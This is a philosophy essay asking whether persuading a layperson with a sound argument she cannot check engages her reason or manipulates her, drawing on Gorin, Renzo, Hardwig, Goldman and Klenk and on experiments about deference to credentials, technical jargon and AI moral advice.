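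The adviser didn't use fear or flattery, but the document probably had some non-rational influence on Mara. She might well have been less impressed if the same 200 steps had been handwritten in pencil on envelopes, though the handwriting has nothing to do with whether the land is worth keeping. Yet it seems harsh to call him manipulative for printing the document. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about dressing up for an interview, which gives little evidence of what someone is like day to day but is not obviously manipulative. Graphic warnings about smoking can also be acceptable even when they tell smokers nothing new.

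An adviser who chose a document's format because it would stop Mara from asking questions couldn't excuse himself by saying that every document has to have some format. The same article gives a similar example, in which Jones is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into people. He uses this as an opportunity to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Jones isn't excused for bumping his rival just because he couldn't avoid bumping into some people.

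A defender of this reading could count some appeals to emotion as rational, but would then need a way to tell which ones are, and the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to help with that. The same problem arises for Mara without any emotion. She accepted step 140 because it seemed right. The agronomist may have done the same, without working through the chemistry from first principles. We would call the agronomist's reaction rational because years of training have made such steps seem right to her mainly when they are. Mara has had no such training. Whether it is rational to accept a step because it seems right therefore depends on what that feeling responds to.

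### Subverting reason

A defender of the bypassing account can concede that manipulators use their victims' reason but say they *subvert* it. Gorin distinguishes three things that subverting reason could mean.

The most obvious way to bypass reason is active interference, which means causing psychological states that stop a person's rational capacities from working properly. If I don't want to see a play with you, I can make you turn back on the way to the theatre by setting off your compulsive worry about the stove. Officials who want more power can frighten the public before introducing a security bill, because frightened people give too much weight to whatever seems to make them safer. The adviser did not do this to Mara, who was calm throughout.

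*Futile Treatment* is Gorin's counterexample to this interpretation. Ms Jackson is ninety and very ill, and Dr Rasmussin expects her to live six months at most. One of her lesser ailments is curable, and she is adamant that she wants the treatment, but it is expensive and scarce, and he has already decided not to give it to her. To avoid hurting or alienating her, he tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90 per cent do, which is equally true. She decides that it is too risky and refuses it, though it was never on offer. Dr Rasmussin seems to have manipulated her by taking advantage of a bias she already had, but he didn't cause any state that prevented her from thinking.

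Perhaps subverting reason means obstructing its purpose, which is to help a person achieve her own ends, given what she believes and values. This explains *Futile Treatment*. Ms Jackson puts great weight on anything that might improve her health or lengthen her life, and the doctor's choice of words led her to turn down something that, by her own standards, she should have wanted. This account doesn't obviously apply to Mara, who wants to do well by the beneficiaries. If the argument is sound and concludes that she ought to sell, selling does well by them.

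Mara is more like another patient Gorin describes, who is severely depressed and can't bring herself to make the choice she thinks best. Her doctor presents the options in a way that gets her to make it. The framing acts as a kind of substitute for the patient's rational capacities, and helps her make the choice they would have led her to. One could say that the adviser's document did something similar for Mara, who had no judgement of her own about soil chemistry for it to obstruct. Gorin thinks the doctor does manipulate the depressed patient, though not wrongly.

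His counterexample to the idea of obstructed ends is *Lucrative Suicide*. Jacques believes in God and has concluded, after long reflection, that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, looks for the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James has not exploited any bias or disturbed Jacques's thinking, and Jacques acted rationally given everything he believed and valued. Yet James surely manipulated him, so manipulation needn't stop people from pursuing their own ends in the way they judge best.

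One response is to give reason a larger purpose, which is to guide people towards what they really have reason to do, whether or not they recognise those reasons. Jacques may have been wrong to think that a godless life has no meaning, or that suicide is the right response to one. If so, James did subvert Jacques's reason on this interpretation, because he exploited a mistake Jacques had already made. But Mara made no such mistake. The adviser gave her good reasons, and she did what they supported. Gorin also rejects this interpretation, because he thinks a person can manipulate somebody towards the right choice using only good reasons.

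None of the three interpretations captures what is odd about Mara's position. Nobody damaged her ability to assess soil chemistry, because she never had it. The larger purpose that Gorin considers leaves open whether it is enough for her to end up doing what the reasons support. A person who can't read a map may follow one to the right village because every road on it happens to lead there, but it would be hard to say that her map-reading guided her.

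### Falling short of one's reasons

Massimo Renzo's account centers on the idea that manipulators use their victims' reason. In *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that manipulating people involves intentionally interfering with their efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, so that they fall short. One example in his 2021 article is Tom Sawyer, who pretends to enjoy painting the fence, and whose friends then decide for themselves to spend the afternoon doing it. Tom needs them to deliberate because he wants them to reach the wrong conclusion.

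Renzo thinks people can fail to do what they have reason to do, or can do it for the wrong reason. If you persuade me to support a policy against discrimination only because my boss will be impressed, I support the right policy for the wrong reason, and you may have manipulated me. The same could be true of Mara, even though selling was the right decision. If she sold because she thought a document that long had to be right, she acted for a bad reason. If she sold because the lower field is turning saline, her reason was good, but she had poor grounds for believing it. Renzo allows for this too, since he thinks manipulators typically affect how we respond to reasons for action by affecting how we respond to reasons for belief.

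But someone also has to interfere on purpose. Renzo illustrates this with a series of cases about a bomb. In the first, Al dislikes Clint and deliberately gives Bianca overwhelming but misleading evidence that Clint is about to kill a large number of people. In another, Al believes what he tells her but is mistaken. In a third, odd lighting causes an optical illusion, and Al has nothing to do with it. Bianca responds reasonably to her evidence in every case, but Al manipulates her only in the first, so we can't tell from her reasoning alone whether someone manipulated her.

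The adviser who checked every line for Mara's sake did not set out to make her fall short. The one who bought the document without reading it may not have either, since he only wanted her to sell and didn't need her to do it for a bad reason. Renzo's account seems to best fit an adviser who made the document needlessly difficult so that Mara would stop thinking about whether to sell.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for all accounts of this type: "reasons" can mean several things. Mara had reason to do what she did given the facts, but she may not have had reason to do it given her evidence. She knew that she was about to make an irreversible sale based on a document she only partly understood, and a second opinion would have cost little by comparison. Whether she responded well to reasons may therefore depend on which sense of "reasons" is used.

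### Too strict or too loose

If bypassing requires that no reasoning takes place, or that someone actively disturbs it, then the adviser engaged Mara's reason. He would also have engaged it with a document that contained a false salinity figure, because she would have read it just as calmly and carefully. On a trickery account, he would still have done wrong if he had included the false figure deliberately. But because this reading of "bypassing" gives the same result for both documents, it explains very little about what it is to engage someone's reason with an argument.

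Looser readings of "bypassing reason" can make ordinary teaching count as manipulation. Suppose a teacher explains why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and the class follows along and believes her. Most of the pupils would also have accepted a slightly garbled explanation. They don't fully understand why they were convinced, and her confident manner probably helped. If that bypasses their reason, and bypassing someone's reason is manipulation, then she manipulates them every day, and so does a doctor who explains to a frightened patient why he needs a blood thinner.

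Some definitions are strict or loose depending on how one reads a single phrase. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), an attempt to persuade people rationally succeeds only if the evidence "withstands their rational scrutiny". The adviser's evidence withstood all the scrutiny Mara could give it, but her scrutiny would not have exposed any flaw. This phrase therefore leaves her case unclear, as the word "recognises" did in Mitchell and Douglas's definition.

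We could instead consider how the arguer treats the listener, rather than what happens in her mind. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) suggests that manipulation is influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, though it denies that any single definition covers every case. This could explain why the teacher is innocent. It would also favour an adviser who told Mara which sections she couldn't check and gave her the name of a soil scientist. But it leaves open whether Mara was using that capacity when she accepted the soil section, and we may need to know that to decide what respecting it required of her adviser.

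Mara's assent isn't linked to the quality of the argument. When an argument engages someone's reason, she should accept it at least partly *because* it is good, so that its quality affects whether she accepts it. No amount of thinking can guarantee this link, and neither can full disclosure, a plain style, or even her making the right decision.

Like checkability, the link would come in degrees. Other people would also have to be able to provide it, or the teacher would again count as bypassing her pupils' reason. Her pupils can't test the explanation, but she may be able to, and she may not have given it if it were wrong. The link can also hold for one part of an argument and fail for another. Mara's own judgement, for example, provides it for the past rents but not for the salinity figure.

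## What a listener responds to when she cannot assess the argument

Mara accepted the adviser's argument, but something other than its quality may have persuaded her. To find out what, we can change one feature of the case at a time and ask whether she would still have sold the land.

### Assessing, trusting and going by appearances

Someone who assesses an argument would change her mind if a premise were false or a step didn't follow. If she relies on her trust in the author instead, she would change her mind on learning that he was incompetent or stood to gain, even if the text were the same. She can also react to surface signs, such as length, technical language or how smoothly the text reads. In that case, she might have rejected the same reasoning from the same author if he had put it more clumsily.

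Trusting the author is a form of deference, which means accepting a conclusion because of who asserts it rather than because one has assessed the case for it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) contrast deference with being persuaded by reasons, using the example of a friend who tells you not to buy an expensive mountain bike. You might not take his word for it, since he knows little about your taste in bikes. But if he reminds you that you only want to ride five flat miles to work, you can see that he is right even if you don't trust him. They add that people often change their minds partly because of the reasons and partly because of who gave them.

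Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, describe a standard distinction in psychology between systematic processing, in which people examine the content of a message, and heuristic processing, in which they rely on shortcuts. The shortcuts include the speaker's expertise, but also his good looks, the number of arguments he gives and the listener's mood. A soil scientist's degree is evidence that she is right about soil, and her listener's good mood isn't, but relying on either counts as heuristic processing. This makes it hard to use the distinction to settle whether persuading someone with an argument she can't check bypasses her reason.

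Trust and surface signs are also hard to tell apart in Mara's case. The length of the document may have impressed her, or she may have inferred that anyone who could write 200 steps about soil and tax must know a lot about them. Trust could even affect how she reads. *Persuasion and Pragmatics* tests a model called the guru effect, which predicts that a credible source can change how people interpret ambiguous material. If that happened to Mara, she found an obscure passage about sodium sensible partly because the adviser wrote it, and then trusted him more because the passage seemed sensible.

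### The counterpart argument

An *unsound counterpart* of the adviser's argument differs from it only in a flaw that Mara could not detect, so that she finds both equally convincing. For example, it might be the same document with a wrong salinity figure. Using this idea, one can argue that the adviser's document did not engage her reason in the way an argument is supposed to:

1. An argument engages someone's reason as an argument only if her assent responds to its quality.
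2. Mara would have accepted an unsound counterpart of the adviser's argument.
3. Therefore, the adviser's argument did not engage her reason as an argument.

The words "as an argument" matter because someone can reason about a document in other ways. If Mara had counted the pages to work out the cost of photocopying them, she would have been reasoning about the document, but not about the case for selling.

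The point still largely holds if Mara can catch a few flaws. Suppose we give her 100 sound arguments about land and a copy of each with one flaw added, and she accepts 95 of the sound arguments and 90 of the flawed copies. If we pick one of the 200 at random and she accepts it, the probability that it is sound rises from 50 per cent to 95/185, or about 51 per cent. If an agronomist who accepts 95 of the sound arguments and 5 of the flawed copies accepts it, the probability rises to 95 per cent.

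Mara and the agronomist respond to sound arguments in the same way, so only their responses to flawed ones distinguish them. Mara's refusals are somewhat more informative than her agreement, since 10 of the 15 arguments she turns down are flawed. But she turns down so few that this gives her little protection against bad advice.

### Would Mara have accepted the counterpart?

Mara would have spotted some flaws, such as a wrong figure for last year's rent. But the second premise only requires some flaw she would have missed, and there are plenty of those in the soil section.

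If one undetectable flaw is enough, though, the argument proves too much, because almost no long argument would then engage anybody's reason. Even mathematicians missed the flaw in Kempe's proof, and the agronomist would presumably miss a flaw too if someone clever enough had hidden it.

The argument is more plausible as a matter of degree, so that the more flaws Mara would miss in a document, the less it engages her reason. We should probably also give more weight to flaws that could easily have been there. An adviser might well confuse saline with sodic soil. Three laboratories are much less likely to conspire to falsify a salt reading, so it hardly counts against Mara that she would have missed that.

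"Would have accepted" is also ambiguous. If the argument had been unsound, a careful adviser might have noticed and not sent it, and Mara would not have accepted it because she would never have seen it. The counterpart argument leaves out this possibility by supposing that the flawed document is already on her desk. That is a fair way to test Mara's own ability to assess arguments, but it doesn't show how likely she was to end up with a bad one.

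### Does assent have to respond to quality?

The first premise is attractive because, without it, the soundness of the adviser's argument has nothing to do with why Mara believes the conclusion, and she would have believed it even if he had got the chemistry wrong.

Still, we don't usually require people to detect every fake. A shopkeeper who holds a banknote up to the light and sees the watermark has checked it, even if a perfect forgery would have fooled him. This is presumably because most forgeries lack a proper watermark, so looking for one usually separates good notes from bad ones. We can ask whether the features Mara responded to usually separate good arguments from bad ones. Some do. She looked for contradictions with what she already knew, which would catch some bad arguments, but she also noticed that the steps read smoothly, which would catch very few.

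A different objection is that "quality" could mean how good the argument is given the evidence Mara has. Suppose a respectable laboratory misprints the salinity figure. The argument is now unsound, but she has as much reason to accept it as before, and it would be strange to accuse her of not responding to reasons. I think this objection works for false premises that she has good grounds to believe, but less well for bad inferences, because then the mistake is on the page in front of her. If the document concludes that the field is sodic because it is saline, nothing in her evidence supports that step, and she accepts it because she doesn't know what the words mean.

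Even if both premises are true, it follows only that the document did not engage Mara's reason *as an argument*. To show that the adviser bypassed her reason altogether, we would also have to rule out other good grounds for believing him, most obviously well-founded trust in him.

### Relying on someone who knows

The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a layman's belief can be rational if he has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it. This holds even if the layman hasn't done the research behind the belief, could not do it, and might not understand the expert's reasons. Otherwise, he says, we would have to call a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture irrational, and the share would grow as more became known.

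Experts are often in the same position. Hardwig describes a 99-author physics paper that measured how often a certain kind of particle event occurs. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps another 50. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or the community knows them and no individual does. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, also argues that trust can ground knowledge.

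Hardwig doesn't think that trust adds to the case for the conclusion. In his view, when Mara learns that the adviser has evidence, she gains evidence about the adviser, but the case for selling is no stronger than before. Hardwig grants that philosophers may disagree about whether to call this evidence for the conclusion too, but says that in any case her reasons depend on the adviser's.

Hardwig says that a layman may have to accept that his objection to an expert is a bad one, even though it still seems good to him. But if Mara's sense that one of the 200 steps is wrong counts for so little, her sense that a step is right can't count for much either. If the adviser's arguments are sound 95 per cent of the time, Mara could be 95 per cent confident in this one without opening the document. If she then reads it with the same poor ability to catch flaws as before and finds it convincing, her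 confidence should rise only to about 95.25 per cent.

If the adviser's arguments are sound only half the time, reading the document should take Mara's confidence only from 50 to 51 per cent. How confident she should be therefore depends almost entirely on how reliable he is. She may not realise this, because it feels to her as if the steps convinced her. If she later learns about his commission, she may decide that his motives don't matter because she thinks she checked the argument herself. If she knew that she had relied on his word, she would want a second opinion.

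Hardwig thinks a layman may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He thinks such personal objections matter more for laymen than for the expert's peers, because a peer can test the argument whatever the expert's motives. But a layman who doesn't realise she is deferring has no reason to raise these objections.

### What an argument shows about its author

Hardwig calls a layman's trust "blind", at least in part. The philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks this concedes too much. In *Experts* (2001), he gives the example of a stranger who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition as you pass him in the street. You have much more reason to believe it if you recognise him as a mathematics professor than if he is nine years old.

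Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of their expertise (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Mara could look into most of these without learning any soil chemistry, but they can all mislead her. A hundred people who agree with the adviser add little evidence if they just repeat whatever a guru says.

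The arguments themselves can help in two ways. Goldman says that a listener has *direct* justification if she is justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they support the conclusion. Direct justification is hard to get when the premises are esoteric, his term for claims in the expert's field that a novice cannot tell are true or false from her own knowledge. Mara has direct justification for the claim about past rents and for very little else.

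*Indirect* justification comes from how the expert argues. Suppose the adviser debates an opponent in front of Mara. He answers every point the opponent makes, and the opponent can't answer his. Mara can't tell whether his answers are correct, but she can reasonably infer that he probably knows more. Goldman describes this as an inference to the best explanation, in which she explains the adviser's performance by his expertise and then infers that his conclusion is more likely to be true. This may be good reasoning, but it is reasoning about the adviser rather than the field.

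The original story has no opponent, so Mara has only the document to go on. It shows that the author can organise a complicated case and use the right vocabulary. Someone who knew nothing about land could hardly have written it. But a dishonest expert could have, and even an honest expert could have written a similar document with an unsound argument.

### When surface signs are evidence

The philosopher Neil Levy holds that responding to cues can be a way of responding to evidence. If he is right, a person who relies on surface signs isn't necessarily irrational. Mara might have noticed over the years that people who number the steps in their reasoning usually know what they are talking about. If that is true where she lives, the numbering is evidence that a speaker is knowledgeable, even if she never consciously thinks about it.

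A polished presentation stops being good evidence of expertise once people can easily fake it. If advisers learn that numbered steps persuade listeners, bad advisers will use them too. Goldman allows that quick, smooth answers may suggest that an expert has thought about the subject before, but he considers them a problematic sign because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where people are willing to pay a lot for it.

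I think Levy's point and the arguments of Hardwig and Goldman successfully defend Mara's trust, but not the role the argument played in persuading her. She may have had excellent reasons to believe that she should sell, but most of them would have been just as good if the adviser had written only "I have checked this carefully, and you should sell." The 200 steps helped to persuade her mainly as a sign that he was competent, and an unsound counterpart would have given her the same sign.

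This shows that something can fail to engage Mara's reason as an argument without bypassing her reason. She could still have gone wrong, either by trusting someone she had no good reason to trust or by being impressed by something unrelated to whether he was right.

Trust may also be less appropriate for some parts of her decision than for others. Landes and colleagues point out that many philosophers find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a priest or an ethics professor says so. One reason they give is that such reliance limits a person's moral growth. That worry doesn't apply to taking someone's word on the salt content of a field. If the adviser's argument includes a judgement about how much the family's attachment to the farm should count, Mara may have good reason to trust him on the salt but weigh the attachment herself.

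### When both sides are convincing

Marin's dieter, who cannot tell which camp has the better studies, is worse off than Mara in one respect. One camp thinks that LDL cholesterol is the important blood marker, and the other prefers the ratio of triglycerides to HDL. We had to imagine a flawed document to apply the counterpart test to Mara, but here the rival argument actually exists, and it supports a completely different diet. If the order in which the dieter meets the two camps decides which one persuades her, then what moves her isn't even a poor sign of quality, because an argument's place in a list of search results has very little to do with whether it is right about cholesterol.

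Marin concludes that the dieter should stay agnostic about the blood markers. But the dieter can still decide what to eat by following the advice of her own doctor, who has medical training and knows her history. Marin thinks the harm comes from online environments that encourage people to overestimate what general reasoning can do in a specialised field.

Hardwig recommends something close to this when experts disagree. He says a rational layperson must then suspend belief or, if that is impossible or undesirable, form a belief on an admittedly nonrational basis. He adds that she can defer to the best experts if she can find out who they are. Goldman is more hopeful that a novice can find some evidence for preferring one side.

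The advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because the dieter has to notice that she can't assess the studies, and each camp's presentation may make her feel that she can. Mara had even less reason to suspect that she couldn't assess the argument, since she heard only one side and didn't see anyone disagree with it.

### Credentials and difficult language

Experiments can show which of these things people respond to. Cooper and colleagues recruited 54 people in and around Princeton to act as jurors and showed them a one-hour video of an invented trial. A man claimed that exposure at work to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. Each side called one scientist. The researchers varied whether the plaintiff's scientist used technical or plain language, and whether his credentials were impressive or more modest. He spoke of "liver disease" in the plain version, for instance,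 and "hepatomegalocytosis" in the technical one. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed equivalent information.

The jurors then estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the illness:

| Plaintiff's scientist | Technical language | Plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Impressive credentials | 95.9% | 52.8% |
| Modest credentials | 49.2% | 69.6% |

Impressive credentials nearly doubled the estimate when the language was technical, but made no significant difference when it was plain. The verdicts followed a similar pattern. After technical testimony, 91 per cent of jurors found for the plaintiff if his scientist had impressive credentials, compared with 64 per cent if he had modest ones. Cooper and colleagues report that this difference is highly significant, with a p-value of 0.001. But if 11 of the 12 jurors in the first group and 10 of the 16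 in the second found for the plaintiff, as the percentages suggest, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.18. The probability estimates are therefore better evidence than the verdicts, though they also come from very small groups.

A juror who thinks "I can't follow this, but he is obviously a leading expert" is doing roughly what Hardwig recommends, so the reliance on credentials doesn't show that anything bypassed the jurors' reason. The top row of the table is more worrying, because the scientist with impressive credentials was much more convincing when he used technical language, even though he gave the same information and had the same background. If that result is real, the jurors were responding to his vocabulary.

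Because the researchers kept the content the same, they could not find out whether jurors would have noticed a bad argument. Jurors who heard plain language ignored the credentials, but they could have been going by something other than the reasoning. Testing the counterpart argument would require giving some jurors sound testimony and others a version with a subtle flaw. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reports that judges, lawyers and juries are all poor at evaluating the quality of expert evidence, and that cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see its flaws.

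Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991), in *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion*, found the same switch from content to credentials outside the courtroom. They gave people a description of a new product and said its inventor was either an expert or a novice. One study varied how long people could look at the description, and another varied how much background knowledge people had. The inventor's expertise made a difference only to people who understood the description poorly.

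In the study that varied the time, giving people less time to read the description was enough to make them rely on the inventor, without making the description more obscure. An adviser who tells Mara that the buyer needs an answer by the evening could have the same effect. But relying on an inventor's expertise is fairly sensible when judging a product one hasn't understood, so this experiment also doesn't separate good trust from bad. Being incomprehensible doesn't always help a message, since people in a pilot study thought less of messages they couldn't understand and blamed the source.

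### Length and equations

There is better evidence that people react to things that have little to do with an argument's quality. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, found that long messages were more persuasive than short ones to people who could recall little about the subject. Mara would be in this group if the subject were soil chemistry. These readers have a rather weak defence, which is that somebody with more to say usually knows more.

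In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two pieces of research from their abstracts, on a scale from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food-sharing and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. He chose one of the two at random and added a sentence containing an equation for a mathematical model of "sequential effects". He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper, and it made no sense in either abstract.

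On average, people rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher. The effect depended on their degree:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

This experiment comes closer to the counterpart test than the others do, because Eriksson made the text itself worse. Many readers rated the worse version higher. The result also fits the idea that a flaw can be undetectable to one reader and obvious to another. Reading a lot of research didn't seem to help, since the equation impressed people who had read over a hundred reports at least as much as it impressed less experienced readers.

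Still, the average effect is small compared with how much the ratings varied, and participants judged the quality of research without having to accept any conclusion. Eriksson also didn't test whether mathematical training explains the difference between fields. Levy's point could apply even here. If research with equations is usually more careful, a sociologist who gives a paper some credit for an equation she can't read is using real but weak evidence, though she can't tell when someone has added the equation for show.

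### Advice with good, absent and absurd reasons

Landes and colleagues tested directly whether people respond to reasons or simply defer, using everyday moral dilemmas. In one, you have promised to sell your laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that you could get $300 for it online. The AI model GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side of each dilemma.

In the first study, 189 people read advice that supposedly came from either ChatGPT or a human with a PhD in philosophy. The advice shifted their judgements by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale. The supposed source made no significant difference, even though participants rated the human as more reliable.

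In the third study, 663 people judged a dilemma before and after an AI adviser recommended the selfish option. One group read good reasons for the recommendation. A second group read only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third group read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and good reasons did not work significantly better. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, though the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it.

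Landes and colleagues infer that people defer to advice if it "seems good enough". On this view, readers check the reasons, but only for obvious signs that something is wrong. They would then respond to quality, but only crudely. Mara would surely have stopped if step 140 had mentioned sentient soil, but she would still have accepted a wrong salinity figure.

I am less sure that the people who read no reasons were deferring. The dilemma already mentions the main reason for selling the laptop online, the extra $100, so they may have found it themselves when they thought about the dilemma again. The experiment also had no group that read the restated dilemma without a recommendation, so we can't tell how much the recommendation contributed. And since anyone can assess these dilemmas, the experiment doesn't show what people do when they can't. At most, it suggests that people sometimes rely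 on advice even when they could work through the reasons.

The second study is more of a problem for the defence of trust. The researchers told 490 people they were helping to test an AI adviser, and had them ask it for advice before it gave its view on one of the dilemmas. It gave half of them sensible answers and the other half useless ones. When one participant asked what to do about teammates who weren't pulling their weight, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. People rated the useless adviser much lower. But when it then gave ordinary advice about the dilemma, the people who had seen its useless answers changed their judgements about as much as those who had seen sensible ones.

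Landes and colleagues think the third study makes it unlikely that the participants were assessing the new advice on its merits. That would have been reasonable, since a bad adviser can still make a good point. If they are right, the participants deferred without taking the adviser's record into account. Hardwig's defence of deference doesn't cover that, because he thinks it is rational to rely on someone if you have good reasons to believe he knows what he is talking about. If Mara were like these participants, she could learn that the adviser had given her neighbour ridiculous advice about drainage, think less of him for it, and still sell the land on his recommendation.

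## Sound arguments from someone who does not care whether they are sound

If Mara relies on the adviser more than on his argument, it matters why he gave her the argument. Gorin argues that one person can manipulate another using only good reasons and sound arguments. In his first example, Jacques kills himself after his cousin argues him out of believing in God. This doesn't quite show Gorin's point, because Jacques arguably had no good reason to kill himself. Gorin therefore adds two cases in which people have good reasons for what they do and act for those reasons.

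### Trust Me and Global Warming

In *Trust Me*, a man plans to tell you a lie in two months. The lie is so outrageous that he doubts you will believe it, so he spends the two months earning your trust. He gives you sensible advice, convinces you of things with sound arguments, makes true claims you can easily verify, and criticises other people when they lie. Then he has to leave the country for good just before the two months are up, and he never tells the lie.

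Gorin thinks this man was manipulating you the whole time, and that you could reasonably say so if you read his journal a year later. Yet he fully engaged your reason. He exploited no bias, and he helped you towards true beliefs and good decisions. Gorin adds that you had good reason to trust him, because the only reason not to would have been a later lie, and he never told one.

In *Global Warming*, Green runs for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She can't win if she makes this central to her campaign, so she asks polling experts what voters care about and adopts the popular position on every other issue, whether or not she agrees with it. She argues persuasively for these policies, wins, and starts cutting emissions aggressively. If the popular policies are also the right ones, people who vote for her because of them are responding to good reasons, but she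 still seems to have manipulated them.

This second case is less convincing than the first. Most of Green's voters oppose her environmental policies, so they may have had less reason to vote for her than they thought, even if she was right about everything else. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* has a cleaner example. A politician who doesn't care about the environment finds that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. We can add that she keeps her promises because she wants to win again.

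### Why a manipulator would use good reasons

Behind these cases is a short argument:

1. Manipulators choose reasons for their effect and don't care about their quality.
2. A good reason is sometimes the most effective one.
3. Therefore, manipulators sometimes use good reasons.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Claudia Mills, and Gorin uses it against her account of manipulation. Mills says that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. She also says that he judges reasons "not by their quality but by their efficacy", and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one or better. Gorin points out that a good reason can also work as well as a bad one or better. Someone who doesn't care about quality has no preference for bad reasons, and if a sound argument will persuade, he has nothing to disguise.

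The argument doesn't quite prove that anyone manipulates *by* giving good reasons. Perhaps a manipulator isn't manipulating while he gives a good reason, just as a forger isn't forging when he signs his own name. The two cases have to show that giving the good reason can itself be manipulation. *Trust Me* does this fairly well, because the man carries out his plan by giving good advice.

Gorin also thinks these cases refute the philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 trickery account. Noggle defined manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them, as the manipulator sees those ideals. But someone who gives you what he takes to be a good argument for a true conclusion isn't trying to make you fall short of those ideals.

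Noggle could reply that the man in *Trust Me* is trying to make you believe a lie, and that the honest advice is the first stage of the attempt. Someone who digs a tunnel towards a bank vault is attempting a robbery even if he never reaches it. This reply seems right, but Noggle would then be conceding that a person can manipulate someone with a sound argument if the argument is part of a larger scheme.

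The reply also doesn't work for Klenk's politician, who isn't planning to lie to anyone about the environment. Klenk considers whether Noggle could say that the politician's voters violate a norm against acting on insincere influences. He thinks this is close to circular, because manipulation would then be the attempt to make someone violate a norm about not being manipulated.

Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, objects to Noggle with a case in which the scheme consists entirely of good arguments. Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D over option A, and Gabby is indifferent between them. Daphne first gives her good reasons for B. Once Gabby is used to B, Daphne persuades her to move to C, and later from C to D. Gabby reasons well at every stage but does not know that Daphne planned the whole sequence. Cohen thinks Daphne manipulated her without leading her astray.

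Noggle has since revised his view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds in his 2025 account that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be a faulty mental state or a choice made from weakness of will. It is hard to find such a mistake in Gabby's choice of D. She is arguably mistaken about Daphne, but many people who take good advice are mistaken about why they received it.

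### Influence that fails to track reasons

If manipulators can use good reasons, they may differ from honest persuaders in how they choose them. In *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin proposes that manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons. Suppose someone trying to persuade you realises that his argument is unsound. If he is sincere, he will typically stop, even if you haven't noticed the mistake, because he wants you to be convinced for the right reasons.

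The man in *Trust Me* would stop giving you good advice for different reasons. He would stop if he learned that you were gullible enough to believe his lie anyway, or too suspicious ever to believe it. The advice would be just as good in either case, but it would no longer be useful to him.

Gorin says that when a manipulated person does what the reasons support, it is in a sense a matter of luck. The manipulator may have worked hard to find a sound argument, and he may even want the person to trust him for good reasons, so that it's harder for somebody else to undo that trust later. But he cares about the quality of the person's reasons only as long as it helps him.

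In the published version of his theory, which Cohen quotes, Gorin says that a manipulator deliberately and non-coercively influences someone to do something, and that one of four further conditions holds:

1. The manipulator believes she lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. He believes she has sufficient reason, but that isn't what motivates him.
3. Her sufficient reason does motivate him, but he leads her to act in light of some other reason.
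4. He uses means that don't reliably track reasons.

*Trust Me* meets the second condition. The third seems to fit a doctor who wants a patient to take a drug because it will help her, but gets her to take it by saying it would please her son. Cohen instead takes this condition to describe people who make sure to give good reasons but have an ulterior motive. The fourth covers influences such as framing effects and background music, and Cohen thinks it is far too broad.

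The definition doesn't clearly cover the adviser who bought his document and never read past the first page. The first three conditions each seem to require a view about whether Mara has sufficient reason to sell, and he may not have one. He might meet the fourth, if handing over an argument he hasn't checked is an unreliable means. The philosopher Marcia Baron, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes him better. She thinks that aiming to get someone to do what you want, while being reckless about how you do it, can be enough for manipulation.

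### Whether the listener sees her reasons

Klenk's account, on which manipulation is always careless, also fits this adviser. Klenk says a manipulator doesn't care whether his method of influence *reveals reasons* to the other person. A method reveals reasons if it helps her to do what the reasons support and to do it because she recognises them. Arguments can do this, and so can pictures or displays of emotion. Klenk compares manipulation with bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speaking without regard for whether what one says is true.

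The word "careless" can mislead, because a manipulator may plan carefully. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk therefore calls this the indifference view. The man in *Trust Me* is indifferent in this sense, though he is hardly lazy.

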